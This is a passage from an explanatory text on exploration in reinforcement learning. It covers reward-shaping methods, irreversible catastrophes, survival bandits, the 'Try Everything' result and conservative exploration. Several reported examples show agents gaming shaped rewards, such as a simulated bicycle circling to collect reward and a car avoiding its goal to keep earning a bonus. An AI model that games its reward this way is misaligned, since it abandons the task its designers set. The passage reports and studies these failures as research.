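where $b_t$ is the bonus with its weight included and $\alpha \ge 0$ is a multiplier that EIPO adjusts during training:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \beta\,\big(J_E(\pi_{\text{explore}}) - J_E(\pi_{\text{task}})\big).$$

If the exploring policy earns less task reward than the task policy, $\alpha$ rises and the bonus counts for relatively less. If it earns more, $\alpha$ falls. (The real update uses a cautious estimate of the difference.)

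For the robot at the screen, the gap is 4 per trip. With $\alpha$ starting at 0 and a step size $\beta$ of 0.01, each update adds 0.04 to $\alpha$. The worse route stops being attractive once $4(1+\alpha)$ exceeds 5, at the seventh update. The designer didn't need to know the noise of the coin or the difference between the routes. The robot still loses reward until then, and each update may take many trips.

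The two policies take turns acting, and while one acts, the other learns from its data. EIPO switches policies when its objective stops improving, because Chen and colleagues found that switching at every iteration hurt performance. It updates $\alpha$ at the end of each stretch in which the exploring policy was learning. Learning from another policy's data works only if the two policies are similar, so the training rule limits how much credit either can get for diverging.

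Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games with random network distillation as the bonus. They ran each method at least five times per game and used task scores from the last hundred episodes of training to estimate the probability that one method outscores another, where 0.5 is a tie. Agents with a fixed bonus weight outscored task-only agents with probability 0.49 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.52), so the bonus did not improve scores on average across the games. EIPO agents outscored task-only agents with probability 0.65 (0.62 to 0.67), fixed-bonus agents with probability above 0.5, and agents whose bonus shrinks on a preset schedule with probability 0.59.

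EIPO might do well on the many easy games but badly on the few that need a bonus. On the games where the fixed bonus had beaten task-only training, EIPO's mean normalised score was 436 (interval 109 to 875), compared with 385 (86 to 757) for the fixed bonus. The intervals are so wide that the difference is not evidence of an improvement, but there is also no sign that EIPO did worse on these games.

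The multiplier changed differently across games. It rose over training in most of them, as expected if exploration matters most at the start, but in *Carnival* it fell late in training and the score jumped. This is evidence against using a single schedule to fade out the bonus in every game. The gains were less consistent when Chen and colleagues kept the same settings but switched to a bonus for prediction error, so the method may still need some tuning.

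Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, object that EIPO has no general guarantee of preserving the best policies. The comparison policy is limited by what it has learned so far. If neither policy has found the better route, both earn the same, the constraint appears satisfied, and $\alpha$ does not increase.

### Bonuses that cancel out

There is an older method that does come with a guarantee. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a designer can add a certain form of extra reward without changing which policies are best. The designer picks a potential $\phi(s)$, a number for each state that expresses how desirable the state is, and for each move from $s$ to $s'$ adds

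$$F = \gamma\phi(s') - \phi(s).$$

Over $N$ steps the additions come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\phi(s_N) - \phi(s_0).$$

This sum telescopes. The first step contributes $+\gamma\phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\phi(s_1)$. These cancel, and so do all the later potentials except the last, which leaves $\gamma^N\phi(s_N) - \phi(s_0)$. In a task that never ends, $\gamma^N\phi(s_N)$ goes to zero if the potential is bounded. The starting state is fixed before the agent acts, so every policy's total changes by the same $-\phi(s_0)$ and their ranking stays the same.

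A simulated bicycle from 1998 was rewarded for moving towards a goal, and it learned to ride in small circles, earning reward on each approach without ever arriving. The subtraction is meant to prevent this. With a potential that measures closeness to the goal, riding away loses what riding back earns, so without discounting the bonus over a full circle adds up to zero.

Episodic tasks need a correction because $\gamma^N\phi(s_N)$ no longer vanishes and the agent can influence the final state $s_N$. Grześ solved this in 2017 by setting the potential to zero at the last step.

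Exploration bonuses still don't fit the formula. A count bonus depends on all earlier visits, and a random network distillation bonus depends on a network that is still being trained, so neither can be written as a difference between fixed numbers assigned to two states.

### Paying the bonus back

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to convert almost any bonus. Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), pays the agent the ordinary bonus $F_n$ at every step except the last. At the last step of the episode it takes everything back:

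$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\gamma^{\,n+1-N}F_n.$$

The powers of $\gamma$ undo the discounting. If a three-step episode has $\gamma = 0.9$ and bonuses of 3 and 2 on the first two steps, the agent receives about −5.93 on the third. Discounted back to the start, that is −4.8, which cancels the first bonus of 3 and the second bonus's discounted value of 1.8.

The proof relies on the fact that, at any point in the episode, the remaining bonuses and the final deduction add up to minus the bonuses already received, which later actions cannot change. This requires that a bonus never depend on actions taken after it. Count-based bonuses and random network distillation meet this requirement, but most empowerment bonuses do not, because they are calculated from what the agent could do next.

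Bonuses that cancel can still make the agent explore, because a learning algorithm raises its estimates near a bonus soon after the agent receives it but may need many episodes to trace the deduction back to the same actions. Forbes and colleagues count this delay as an advantage, since the bonus can guide the agent early on and lose its influence later. However, the agent may also learn for a while that everything near the end of an episode is bad. A normalised version subtracts the average bonus from each bonus so that the deduction averages zero.

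The same researchers then generalised PBIM to generalised reward matching (GRM), which can subtract a bonus at any time, provided it subtracts each bonus exactly once and never before the agent receives it. They prove that every such bonus preserves the best policies, and that every potential-based reward that preserves them can be written this way. In their experiments, GRM subtracted each bonus after 1 step or 10 steps, or at the end of the episode if that came sooner.

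One test was DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In the setting where the bonus distorted the task most, agents trained only on the task reward practically never reached the goal. Agents with the unmodified bonus learned to reach it after 6.1 million training steps, but they spent extra time collecting bonuses and took 62 steps per episode. With GRM and a delay of 10, agents learned after 1.2 million steps and took 38 per episode. Agents with normalised PBIM learned about as fast but took 51 steps per episode, and those with unnormalised PBIM never learned the task. All of these corrected bonuses have the same guarantee about which policies are best under the modified reward, but training may still fail to find one of those policies.

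The guarantee also makes the bonus less effective at encouraging exploration. If a whole delivery trip consists of one choice between two routes, the first step is also the last, so PBIM gives no bonus and the robot has no added reason to try the new route. In a longer trip, PBIM gives the bonus and takes it back within the episode. A learner that rates each choice by the total reward of its episode therefore gets no lasting push to explore. One that works from step-by-step estimates can still be drawn to explore until those estimates are accurate, so the agent explores less as it gets better at optimising.

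Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) similarly object in *BAMDP Shaping* that cancelling a bonus at the end of the episode treats the information it rewarded as worthless from then on, although data can remain useful after the episode. The purpose of across-episode exploration is to collect data for that later use.

### Potentials over everything learned so far

Their alternative is a potential that depends on the agent's entire history. A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP, is the formal setting already described, in which an agent plans for changes in its own beliefs. Its state includes everything the agent has observed since training began, written $h_t$. A learning algorithm is then a kind of policy, since it maps a history to the next action. The extra reward is

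$$F(h_t) = \gamma\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1}),$$

and $\phi$ can now measure information as well as position, for instance by counting the different places the agent has ever visited.

Lidayan and colleagues first apply this to meta-learning, in which an outer process trains a learning algorithm on many environments drawn from some distribution. Only the outer process receives the extra reward. The sum telescopes as before, so each algorithm's total reward over its lifetime changes by $-\phi(h_0)$, which is the same for all of them. An algorithm that is best with the added reward is therefore best without it, and one within some margin of the best stays within that margin. They also prove a converse, that any bonus not of this form makes the wrong algorithm optimal in some environment.

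The researchers tested this on a two-armed bandit in which one arm, chosen at random, gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. The trained algorithm had ten pulls to find the good arm and use it. Without a bonus, the outer process took a long time to stop producing algorithms that tried both arms too much. The researchers then set the potential to the number of pulls of whichever arm had given a reward first, which favours sticking with a winner. Regret fell sooner, and the outer process still arrived at the best strategy. When they gave the same count directly as a bonus, the outer process settled on algorithms that stick with that arm too rigidly. If the bad arm happens to give a reward first, such an algorithm keeps pulling it, losing an average of 0.8 per pull compared with the good arm.

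Ordinary reinforcement learning is harder, because training there optimises the return of one episode at a time. If an episode starts at training step $t$ and lasts $N$ steps, the additions come to

$$\gamma^N\phi(h_{t+N}) - \phi(h_t).$$

The agent can influence the first term by learning something, and Lidayan and colleagues deliberately keep this term. It rewards the agent for finishing the episode with a higher potential than it would otherwise have had, as an incentive to collect data for later episodes must.

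To stop this term from permanently distorting the policy, they require the potential to be bounded and never to fall during training. Such a potential can rise by a given amount only a finite number of times, so for any margin $\varepsilon$ there is a point in training after which it has less than $\varepsilon$ left to gain along the path training takes. From then on, a policy that maximises the modified reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy for the task. The theorem doesn't establish when that point comes. The proof assumes episodes of equal length, so when an episode ends early, the designer has to add the rest of the shaping reward at the final step.

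A potential-based bonus works well for the two delivery routes, worth 10 and 6. If the potential is 20 times the number of different routes the robot has ever tried, and there is no discounting, the first trip on the new route earns a bonus of 20 and later trips earn nothing. The robot therefore returns to the old route after losing 4, compared with the 96 it lost under the fading count bonus with a weight of 20. If the new route's reward varied from day to day, one trip would not be enough to judge it, and the designer would need a potential that rises over several visits.

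Mountain Car is a harder test. An underpowered car sits in a valley and must rock back and forth to reach a flag on the hill, losing 1 unit of reward per step for up to 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues ran each design ten times. A direct bonus for distance from the valley floor made the car swing further early on, but the car eventually avoided the flag and kept collecting bonuses. A classic potential based on the same distance left the best policy unchanged but did not speed up learning. Lidayan and colleagues suggest this was because the car lost reward whenever it rolled back, which it has to do to build up speed. The version that worked used the greatest distance the car had reached so far in training, smoothed over time. That number never falls, even when the car rolls back, and the width of the track limits it. With this version, the car learned to reach the flag sooner than it did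 without a bonus, and kept doing so.

The idea also extends to the noisy-TV problem. The designer can base the bonus on the best accuracy the agent's model has reached on a fixed set of examples, which watching static cannot keep raising, instead of rewarding every failed prediction. In a small simulation with eight states, the usual prediction-error bonus reliably trapped agents in front of the television when its weight was high enough. Agents with a corrected bonus, which also included a classic potential for unfamiliar states, found the real reward.

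It is uncertain how far such proofs carry over to large neural networks. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of rewards that change during training, finds that theory gives little direct guidance on how such rewards interact with neural-network approximation or with the reuse of stored experience. One difficulty is that stored bonuses may come from different stages of training, in which case the terms that should cancel may no longer match.

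### A good final policy with an expensive past

Most of these guarantees concern what happens after learning. The theorem for ordinary reinforcement learning shows that $V^* - V_k$, the regret from episode $k$ alone, eventually becomes small, provided that training maximises the modified reward. It does not limit the cumulative regret. The agent could crash ten times or ten thousand times, at −1,000 each, before the unspecified point at which the guarantee takes effect.

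In Cliff Walking, one of the tests by Forbes and colleagues, an agent crosses a grid along the edge of a cliff and receives −100 for falling and 100 for arriving. With a large random-network-distillation bonus, agents needed about 4,000 episodes to match what task-only agents achieved in about 500. The corrected bonuses removed much of the delay. But all of these agents started out moving at random and learned to keep away from the cliff by falling off it. In a simulation, each fall only loses the agent 100 points and forces a restart, but the guarantee would be the same if the falls were real.

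A corrected bonus can still reward the first disaster. If the potential counts the different states an agent has visited, it goes up by one when the agent first crashes a car, as it does for any other new state. The correction stops the agent from crashing again to collect the same bonus, but that doesn't help if a single crash is catastrophic.

EIPO requires the exploring policy to match another policy's task reward during training, but only on average, and it raises the weight on task reward, $\alpha$, only after the exploring policy has fallen short. In a small navigation test by Chen and colleagues, $\alpha$ fell during the first half-million steps, so the bonus gained influence while the agent knew least about its surroundings. Limits that hold from the first episode need a different construction.

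The meta-learning theorem covers more. The quantity it preserves is

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}_{M\sim p}\left[\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right]\right],$$

where $M$ is an environment drawn from the prior $p$ and the inner sum runs over the algorithm's whole life in it. Every mistake made while learning lowers this total, so a Bayes-optimal algorithm, which maximises it, explores only where the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. The protection covers the finished algorithm when it meets a new environment. It doesn't extend to the worse algorithms that the outer process tries on the way, so meta-training still needs a setting where failures do no harm.

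Lidayan and colleagues illustrate such an algorithm with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed worth 21 units of reward per step. A nearby bush is worth 150 per step with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and each move between the plants reduces reward by 5. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 420. Visiting the bush and then settling on the better plant is worth about 600, so the Bayes-optimal caterpillar visits the bush. A learner that assumes it will never revise its plan values moving to the bush at only 280, because it expects to stay there whatever it finds. It therefore stays on the weed and never learns what the bush is worth.

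The caterpillar's choice depends on its prior. If it gave food in the bush a probability below about 2.8%, it would never look and could miss a full bush, like the Bayesian agent that gave up on action 1. The opposite error, exploring when it shouldn't, is worse. Suppose the bush holds a predator with probability 0.5, food with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and that a caterpillar that meets the predator dies and earns nothing more. Going is then worth about 422, still slightly more than staying, so the Bayes-optimal caterpillar accepts an even chance of being eaten. In this calculation, death counts only as the loss of future reward. If the prior left the predator out, the caterpillar would expect 600 and go to the bush no matter how likely the predator really was.

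## When does the cost of exploration become dangerous?

A caterpillar eaten in the bush lost future reward, and so did one that settled on the poorer plant. Both losses counted the same in the calculation, but designers have reason to separate them. The delivery robot, whose known route is worth 10 per trip and whose new route is worth 6, is an example of how to do this.

If the robot tries the new route and finds it slow, it loses 4, and one better route discovered later can make up for many such trips. If the robot sometimes crashes on the new route, it might lose 1,000 each time, with its owner sending out a replacement the next morning. This loss is large and can happen again, but it is finite, and a hundred good trips make up for it. If nobody replaces the robot, or if the crash damages a wheel and keeps it off half the streets for good, the robot has entered a trap, a state from which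 it cannot return to the states it could reach before. The size of that loss depends on how long the robot would otherwise have worked. A fatal crash loses 10,000 with 1,000 trips to go and 10 million with a million to go.

Whether a loss is permanent also depends on who bears it. A company with a thousand robots can carry on after losing one and use the data from the crash to improve the others, but a pedestrian hit by the robot cannot be replaced. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses "catastrophe" for irreparable errors, and points out that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

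A longer future gives a learner more to lose from exploring but also more to gain, so it does not necessarily make the learner careful. Suppose the first trip on the new route carries a 1% risk of a fatal crash, later trips carry none, and there is a probability $q$ that the route yields a reward of 12 per trip instead of 10. With a long enough future, a robot that counts only reward should accept the risk of a crash for this modest improvement if $q$ is above about 5%, because the expected loss from a crash and the expected gain from a better route both grow in proportion to the number of trips left.

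### Why most guarantees assume a way back

Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can never get permanently stuck. Cohen and colleagues describe the usual assumption, ergodicity, under which a suitable policy can take the agent from any state to any other with probability 1. Regret theorists often assume a "communicating" environment, which also rules out states with no way back. In episodic tasks, resets keep the agent from being stuck beyond the end of an episode.

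A single mistake can lose only a limited amount of reward if the learner can always recover within a fixed time or is reset after each episode. For example, if a robot can always get back to its depot within three trips, and each trip earns between 0 and 10, a wrong turn loses it at most about 30. With resets, a mistake loses at most the difference in reward between the best and worst possible episodes. In either case, the learner's average regret goes to zero if it makes mistakes more and more rarely. Without such a limit, a single mistake can lose an amount of reward proportional to the length of the remaining run.

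Plaut and colleagues illustrate the danger with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two doors, and nothing indicates which is which. One leads to Heaven, where the reward is 1 at every step forever, and the other leads to Hell, where it is always 0. If the agent picks the left door with probability $p$, its expected regret over $n$ steps is $(1-p)n$ if Heaven is on the left and $pn$ if it is on the right. These add up to $n$, so the expected regret is at least $n/2$ in at least one of the two cases. Learning can't help, because the agent gets no evidence until it has chosen.

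Researchers who want a guarantee must therefore make an assumption. Plaut and colleagues sort the options into recoverable errors, prior knowledge of what is dangerous, and outside help, and they find that the first is by far the most common. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still uses it, assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, to derive the minimum reward a learner must lose in environments with many states.

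The assumption also has a less obvious form, in which some guarantees compare the agent with the best policy from its current situation instead of from the start. An agent that has entered Hell still meets such a guarantee, since every action there is equally good.

### A small risk, repeated

The robot took the worse route 24 times with a bonus weight of 20 and 99 times with a weight of 40. Suppose each trip on that route also carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, which the robot doesn't know about. The chance of at least one catastrophe in $m$ trips is

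$$1 - 0.99^{m},$$

which is 21% for 24 trips and 63% for 99. The robot whose estimates still contained old bonuses made 86 trips, for a risk of 58%. The one held by the coin-toss screen has about one chance in 23,000 of getting through its first 1,000 trips.

A learner with very low regret faces the same risk, but it accumulates more slowly. Suppose the robot explores at the logarithmic rate of a good bandit algorithm, taking the new route $25\ln n$ times in $n$ trips. Each crash loses 1,000 in reward, and the owner always sends a replacement. Each trip on the new route loses 4 in ordinary reward and an average of 10 more from crashes.

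| Trips in total | Trips on the new route | Chance of at least one crash | Average loss per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 173 | 82% | 2.4 |
| 1 million | 345 | 97% | 0.005 |
| 1 billion | 518 | 99.5% | 0.000007 |

The average loss goes to zero because $\ln n$ grows much more slowly than $n$. But the number of trips on the new route still grows without limit, and the chance of never crashing falls roughly as $n^{-1/4}$, so a learner that is excellent by the usual standard is almost certain to crash eventually.

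If nobody replaces a wrecked robot, it loses 10 on every trip it can't make, so its average regret compared with following the best policy from the start no longer goes to zero. Regret measured from the robot's current state still goes to zero, because no policy can earn anything with a wrecked robot.

*The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) studies a bandit in which losses can end the game. The learner starts with a budget, adds every reward to it, subtracts every loss, and must stop permanently when it runs out. They suggest that in a drug trial, an ethics committee might set the budget so that the trial stops if patients do too badly. They prove that no policy can keep its regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, as ordinary bandit algorithms easily do when losses can't end the game. With a small budget, the learner may have to stop before it has found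 out which arm is better, and it then forfeits all the remaining rounds.

Early choices strongly affect the risk of going broke. Consider a learner that starts with a budget of 5 units and wins or loses 1 unit on each pull. If it always uses an arm that wins 60% of the time, it has a 13% chance of eventually going broke, even with no limit on the number of pulls. With an arm that wins 55% of the time, the chance is 37%. Starting with 10 units instead of 5 lowers the 13% to 1.7%. The learner therefore does best to build up a reserve with an arm that already looks good and explore later, when losses are less likely to ruin it.

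Riou and colleagues treat the regret in runs without ruin and the probability of ruin as separate quantities. They derive a lower bound on the probability of ruin and find policies that match it. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) instead combines expected reward and avoidance of ruin in one objective, with a parameter that sets the weight on avoiding ruin. Somebody has to choose that parameter, and Ray and colleagues had the same difficulty with the penalty for a crash.

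### An agent that has to try everything

Low regret in a world with traps may simply be too much to ask for. Cohen, Catt and Hutter looked at a weaker demand, asymptotic optimality, which requires only that the agent eventually does as well as it can from wherever it is. Write $h_{<t}$ for everything that has happened before step $t$, and let $V$ be the agent's expected discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment $\nu$, with probability 1,

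$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\right] = 0.$$

An environment is computable if a computer program could calculate its probabilities. It does not need resets or stable rules, and it may contain traps. Both values start from the agent's actual history, so a trapped agent can still meet the definition. The weak version requires only that the gap between them, averaged over time, shrink to zero.

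The second premise, the No Heaven assumption, is that no course of action in the agent's true environment leads to a value approaching 1, meaning near-maximal reward from then on. The agent may still get the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as enough steps with lower reward come in between.

They derive the Try Everything lemma from these premises. If a kind of situation keeps coming up and a program could recognise it, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, respond to it infinitely often by following any given computable plan for any given number of steps $m$.

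The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot takes the new route three times and then never again. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the robot takes the route a fourth time, after which every reward is maximal forever. This world is also computable, so the robot has to do well in it. But the robot has seen nothing that distinguishes the two worlds, so it behaves the same way in both and stays off the route. In the second world it is always one trip away from a value of 1, while by the No Heaven assumption its actual value stays below that. This gap never closes, which contradicts the premise that the robot is asymptotically optimal. The same argument works for any other final number of tries, and an induction on $m$ extends it to longer plans.

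Lai and Robbins also compared two worlds, but in their alternative world an arm was just slightly better than the best arm in the original. Here the alternative can be far-fetched, such as a world where a heaven opens on the fourth delivery, and the agent still has to check for it, even if doing so could destroy the agent.

Cohen and colleagues call an event accessible infinitely often if a computable plan can bring it about from a recognisable situation that recurs forever. Following the plan for some number of steps $k$ from that situation must bring about the event with a probability above a fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. By the lemma, the agent follows this plan again and again. The probability that the event has not happened after $j$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^j$, which goes to zero as $j$ grows. So every event either happens or stops being accessible. When the event is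 the agent's destruction, the theorem implies that the agent either gets destroyed or reaches a point where its destruction is no longer accessible, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation.

An agent is "incapacitated" here if its destruction is no longer accessible, meaning that after a certain time it will never again have a recognisable opportunity to cause its own destruction with even a small fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues chose the word because an advanced agent in the real world could hardly reach that condition without losing a great deal of ability. They compare such an agent to a patient in a mental hospital, where the staff know that even a pen gives someone the capacity to destroy himself. They also concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself.

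The definition also covers harmless cases. If the city walls off the one dangerous bridge, the robot counts as incapacitated even though it delivers parcels as before. The theorem is therefore most worrying for agents with wide powers in environments where nobody can block off the dangers. The theorem also gives no timescale. A robot that took the new route on trips 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would take it infinitely often, but it would need more than 8 million trips to reach 24 tries. Until then, it would have at least a 79% chance of having avoided the catastrophe.

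Agents that meet the premise exist, at least in theory. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents one named Inq and proves that it is strongly asymptotically optimal when its horizon is bounded. Like an agent with an information-gain bonus, Inq is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Cohen and colleagues report that Inq and two similar agents satisfy the Try Everything lemma even where a heaven is accessible, and that exploration destroys or incapacitates all three.

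### Ways out of the theorem

The theorem depends heavily on the words "every computable environment". An agent that may ignore some of these environments doesn't have to check for the heavens in them. One reader commented on Cohen's LessWrong post about the paper, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, that the class includes universes whose laws of physics change tomorrow, and that he knows the real laws won't. Cohen replied that he is only pretty sure of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

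Both are partly right. A robot that can rule out absurd worlds doesn't have to try every absurd plan, but it still doesn't know whether the ice on this particular bridge will hold. To learn that, it needs knowledge that connects something it can safely observe with the thing it must not try. For example, the two-door problem would be trivial if the robot knew that a skull on a door always marks Hell.

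Rohin Shah gave an everyday example in the same discussion. He tries foods without knowing how much he will like them, but is confident that they will not poison him. An agent with a good model of the world could likewise look for places where it is uncertain about the reward but confident that nothing will go permanently wrong. Shah noted that this is quite different from the usual meaning of exploration in reinforcement learning. The approach also depends on the agent's confidence being justified, and an agent can be confidently wrong about a danger it has never encountered.

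A second way out is to aim at something other than asymptotic optimality. Wei Dai, another commenter, asked why the paper did not recommend Bayes-optimality. The standard model of a Bayes-optimal agent is AIXI, an uncomputable agent that starts with some probability for every computable environment and plans accordingly. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring, like the agent that gave up on action 1, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Cohen answered that almost any policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. A Bayes-optimal agent may balance learning and safety better than one that tries everything, but it isn't guaranteed to strike the right balance.

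More recent papers disagree about whether it is good for an agent to stop exploring. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents it as a strength that AIXI explores where it expects to learn something useful and stops by itself once it is certain enough. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever acting optimally, and suggests adding exploration to fix this, for example with Thompson sampling. In Thompson sampling, the agent repeatedly picks a world at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that world were real. But this is one of the three methods that Cohen and colleagues examined, and in a dangerous world it would eventually get the agent destroyed or incapacitated.

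Perhaps one could settle for slightly less than full optimality. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove that an agent called AIQI eventually comes within a chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value, provided its predictor gives some weight to the truth about the agent's future rewards. AIQI predicts the return of each action directly, without a model of the environment, and takes a random action with a fixed probability $\tau$. The theorem requires $\tau$ to be at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$. With a margin of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, that allows at most one random action per 10,000 steps on average.

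This is very little exploration, but it never stops. At every step each action has a probability of at least $\tau$ divided by the number of actions, so any finite sequence of actions that remains available will eventually occur. If one of four available actions is always fatal, AIQI at this rate picks it by chance about once in 40,000 steps. Its guarantee still holds afterward, because it too is about performance from whatever situation the agent has ended up in.

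The margin removes the need to try everything only for an agent that is already doing very well. An agent that is allowed to fall short by 0.1 can ignore an imagined heaven worth 1 if its value is 0.95, but if its value stays around 0.6, the heaven argument still applies.

The remaining option Plaut and colleagues list is outside help. They prove that an agent that can ask a mentor questions can achieve low regret even when some errors are irreversible, under conditions a later section discusses. Theory offers little guidance for agents that have neither help nor suitable prior knowledge. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, which introduces a theory for agents whose hypotheses describe only part of the world, calls how to act when there might be traps a big open question for both that theory and the classical one.

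### Learning about crashes by crashing

One of the "curiosity" paper's three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing out on a great deal. He could jump off low walls, but that gave him little evidence about what would happen from a great height.

The robot on the new route is in much the same position. Suppose it initially assigns equal probability to the route being safe and to the route carrying a 1% crash risk per trip. After 24 trips without a crash, the probability it assigns to the risk has fallen only from 50% to 44%, and after 99 trips to 27%. Getting below 5% takes nearly 300 crash-free trips, and if the risk is real, the robot has only about a 5% chance of surviving that many. If the possible risk is one in a million per trip, getting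 below 5% takes about 3 million crash-free trips.

A crash, on the other hand, settles the matter at once. The robot can expect about 0.005 bits of information from its first trip, and more than 99% of that comes from the case in which it crashes. An exploration bonus based on information gain therefore rewards almost nothing on this route except the chance of a crash.

The robot needs more than one crash to learn how large the risk is or what leads up to an accident. To estimate a risk of about 1% with a typical relative error of 20%, it would need around 25 crashes, or about 2,500 trips. A neural network learning to recognise the warning signs may need many more examples, and may later forget the few it has had. A company that replaces its robots and shares their data can collect these examples at a loss of 1,000 per crash, but a robot whose first crash permanently ends its operation can't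 use the data from even that crash.

An agent that learns only by trial has to cause catastrophes to get data about them, even though it is supposed to avoid them. The robot can learn about crashes from another source, or it can stay on the route it knows and never find out whether the other one was better.

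## Can exploration be limited to what a known safe policy can pay for?

A robot that follows a known route collects reward steadily, and it can risk part of that reward to try other routes. Researchers call this conservative exploration. It requires a baseline policy, a known policy with acceptable performance that the learner can fall back on. The designers choose the share $\alpha$ of the baseline's reward that they are willing to lose. After any number of episodes, the learner's total reward must be at least $1-\alpha$ times what the baseline would have collected by then.

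Suppose each episode is a day of deliveries, the baseline earns a reward of 100 a day, and the tolerated loss is 10%. The robot then has to average at least 90 a day, so each day on the baseline adds 10 to its surplus. After nine such days the surplus is 90, and the robot can earn nothing on the tenth day, because its total of 900 is exactly 90% of the 1,000 that the baseline would have earned. The surplus is then zero and has to be rebuilt. A day that earns 60 uses only 30 of the surplus, which takes three baseline days to build up. A day that earns 95 adds 5 to the surplus, even though it is worse than a baseline day.

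### From websites to episodes

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) introduced the idea in *Conservative Bandits* with a fictional company called Zonlex. Its manager wants to test new versions of the landing page, but the company needs cash and can't afford to fall more than 10% below its usual revenue at any time. Standard bandit algorithms explore most at the beginning, when there is no surplus yet to offset losses.

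The surplus, which Wu and colleagues call the budget, after $t$ rounds is

$$Z_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s} - (1-\alpha)\,t\,\mu_0,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the baseline's average reward and $\mu_{I_s}$ that of the arm chosen in round $s$. The learner can't calculate this exactly, because it doesn't know the averages of the other arms. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, therefore uses both ends of its confidence intervals. It lets the upper ends propose an arm, as ordinary UCB does. Then it works out what the budget would be after playing that arm if every uncertain arm were only as good as the lower end of its interval. If the result is zero or more, it plays the proposed arm, and otherwise it plays the baseline. An arm it has never tried counts as worth nothing, so with a tolerance of 10% the first trial has to wait for nine baseline rounds. As data come in, the intervals narrow and the algorithm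 needs the baseline less often.

A simpler plan is to play the baseline until the surplus covers everything ordinary UCB might lose over the whole run. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the regret guarantee by roughly $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, whereas Conservative UCB adds a term of roughly $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ for $K$ alternative arms, ignoring logarithms. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid such an added term in the worst case, even if the company checks its revenue only at the end.

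All of this concerns expected reward. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that nobody can guarantee the learner will always receive nearly as much reward as the baseline would have, since even the best policy can have a run of bad luck. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* does set a minimum for the reward actually received, in bandits. This is feasible in the delivery example if the baseline earns exactly 100 every day and the robot can never earn less than zero in a day, because it can then save the full 90 before each trial.

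Garcelon and colleagues extended conservative exploration from bandits to reinforcement learning, where an action also changes the agent's situation. A step that looks cheap may lead somewhere from which even the baseline performs badly, so going back to the baseline doesn't necessarily rebuild the surplus. Episodes with resets remove this difficulty. If $V^{\pi_j}$ is the expected reward of the policy used in episode $j$ and $V^{\pi_b}$ that of the baseline, the limit after $k$ episodes is

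$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} V^{\pi_j} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,k\,V^{\pi_b},$$

which has the same form as in the bandit. For tasks that never reset, Garcelon and colleagues assume ergodicity, which excludes traps. In their simulated stockroom, where a manager orders goods each month against random demand, the conservative algorithm kept within the limit at every tolerance they tried. The same algorithm without the limit broke it often in the first 15,000 of 70,000 steps, especially when the tolerance was small.

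These algorithms estimate how every action changes the state, which is impractical in large or continuous environments. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) instead estimates a new policy's reward from old episodes, giving more weight to episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. Its guarantee requires that no policy under consideration differ too much from the mixture of policies already used, because the old episodes contain no evidence about behavior that no earlier policy produced.

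### A limit on every episode

A surplus from earlier days doesn't help the customers who get no parcels on the tenth day. The stricter rule requires the policy used on each day to have an expected reward of at least 90, however well the earlier days went. The robot therefore has to limit how much expected reward it gives up to explore each day.

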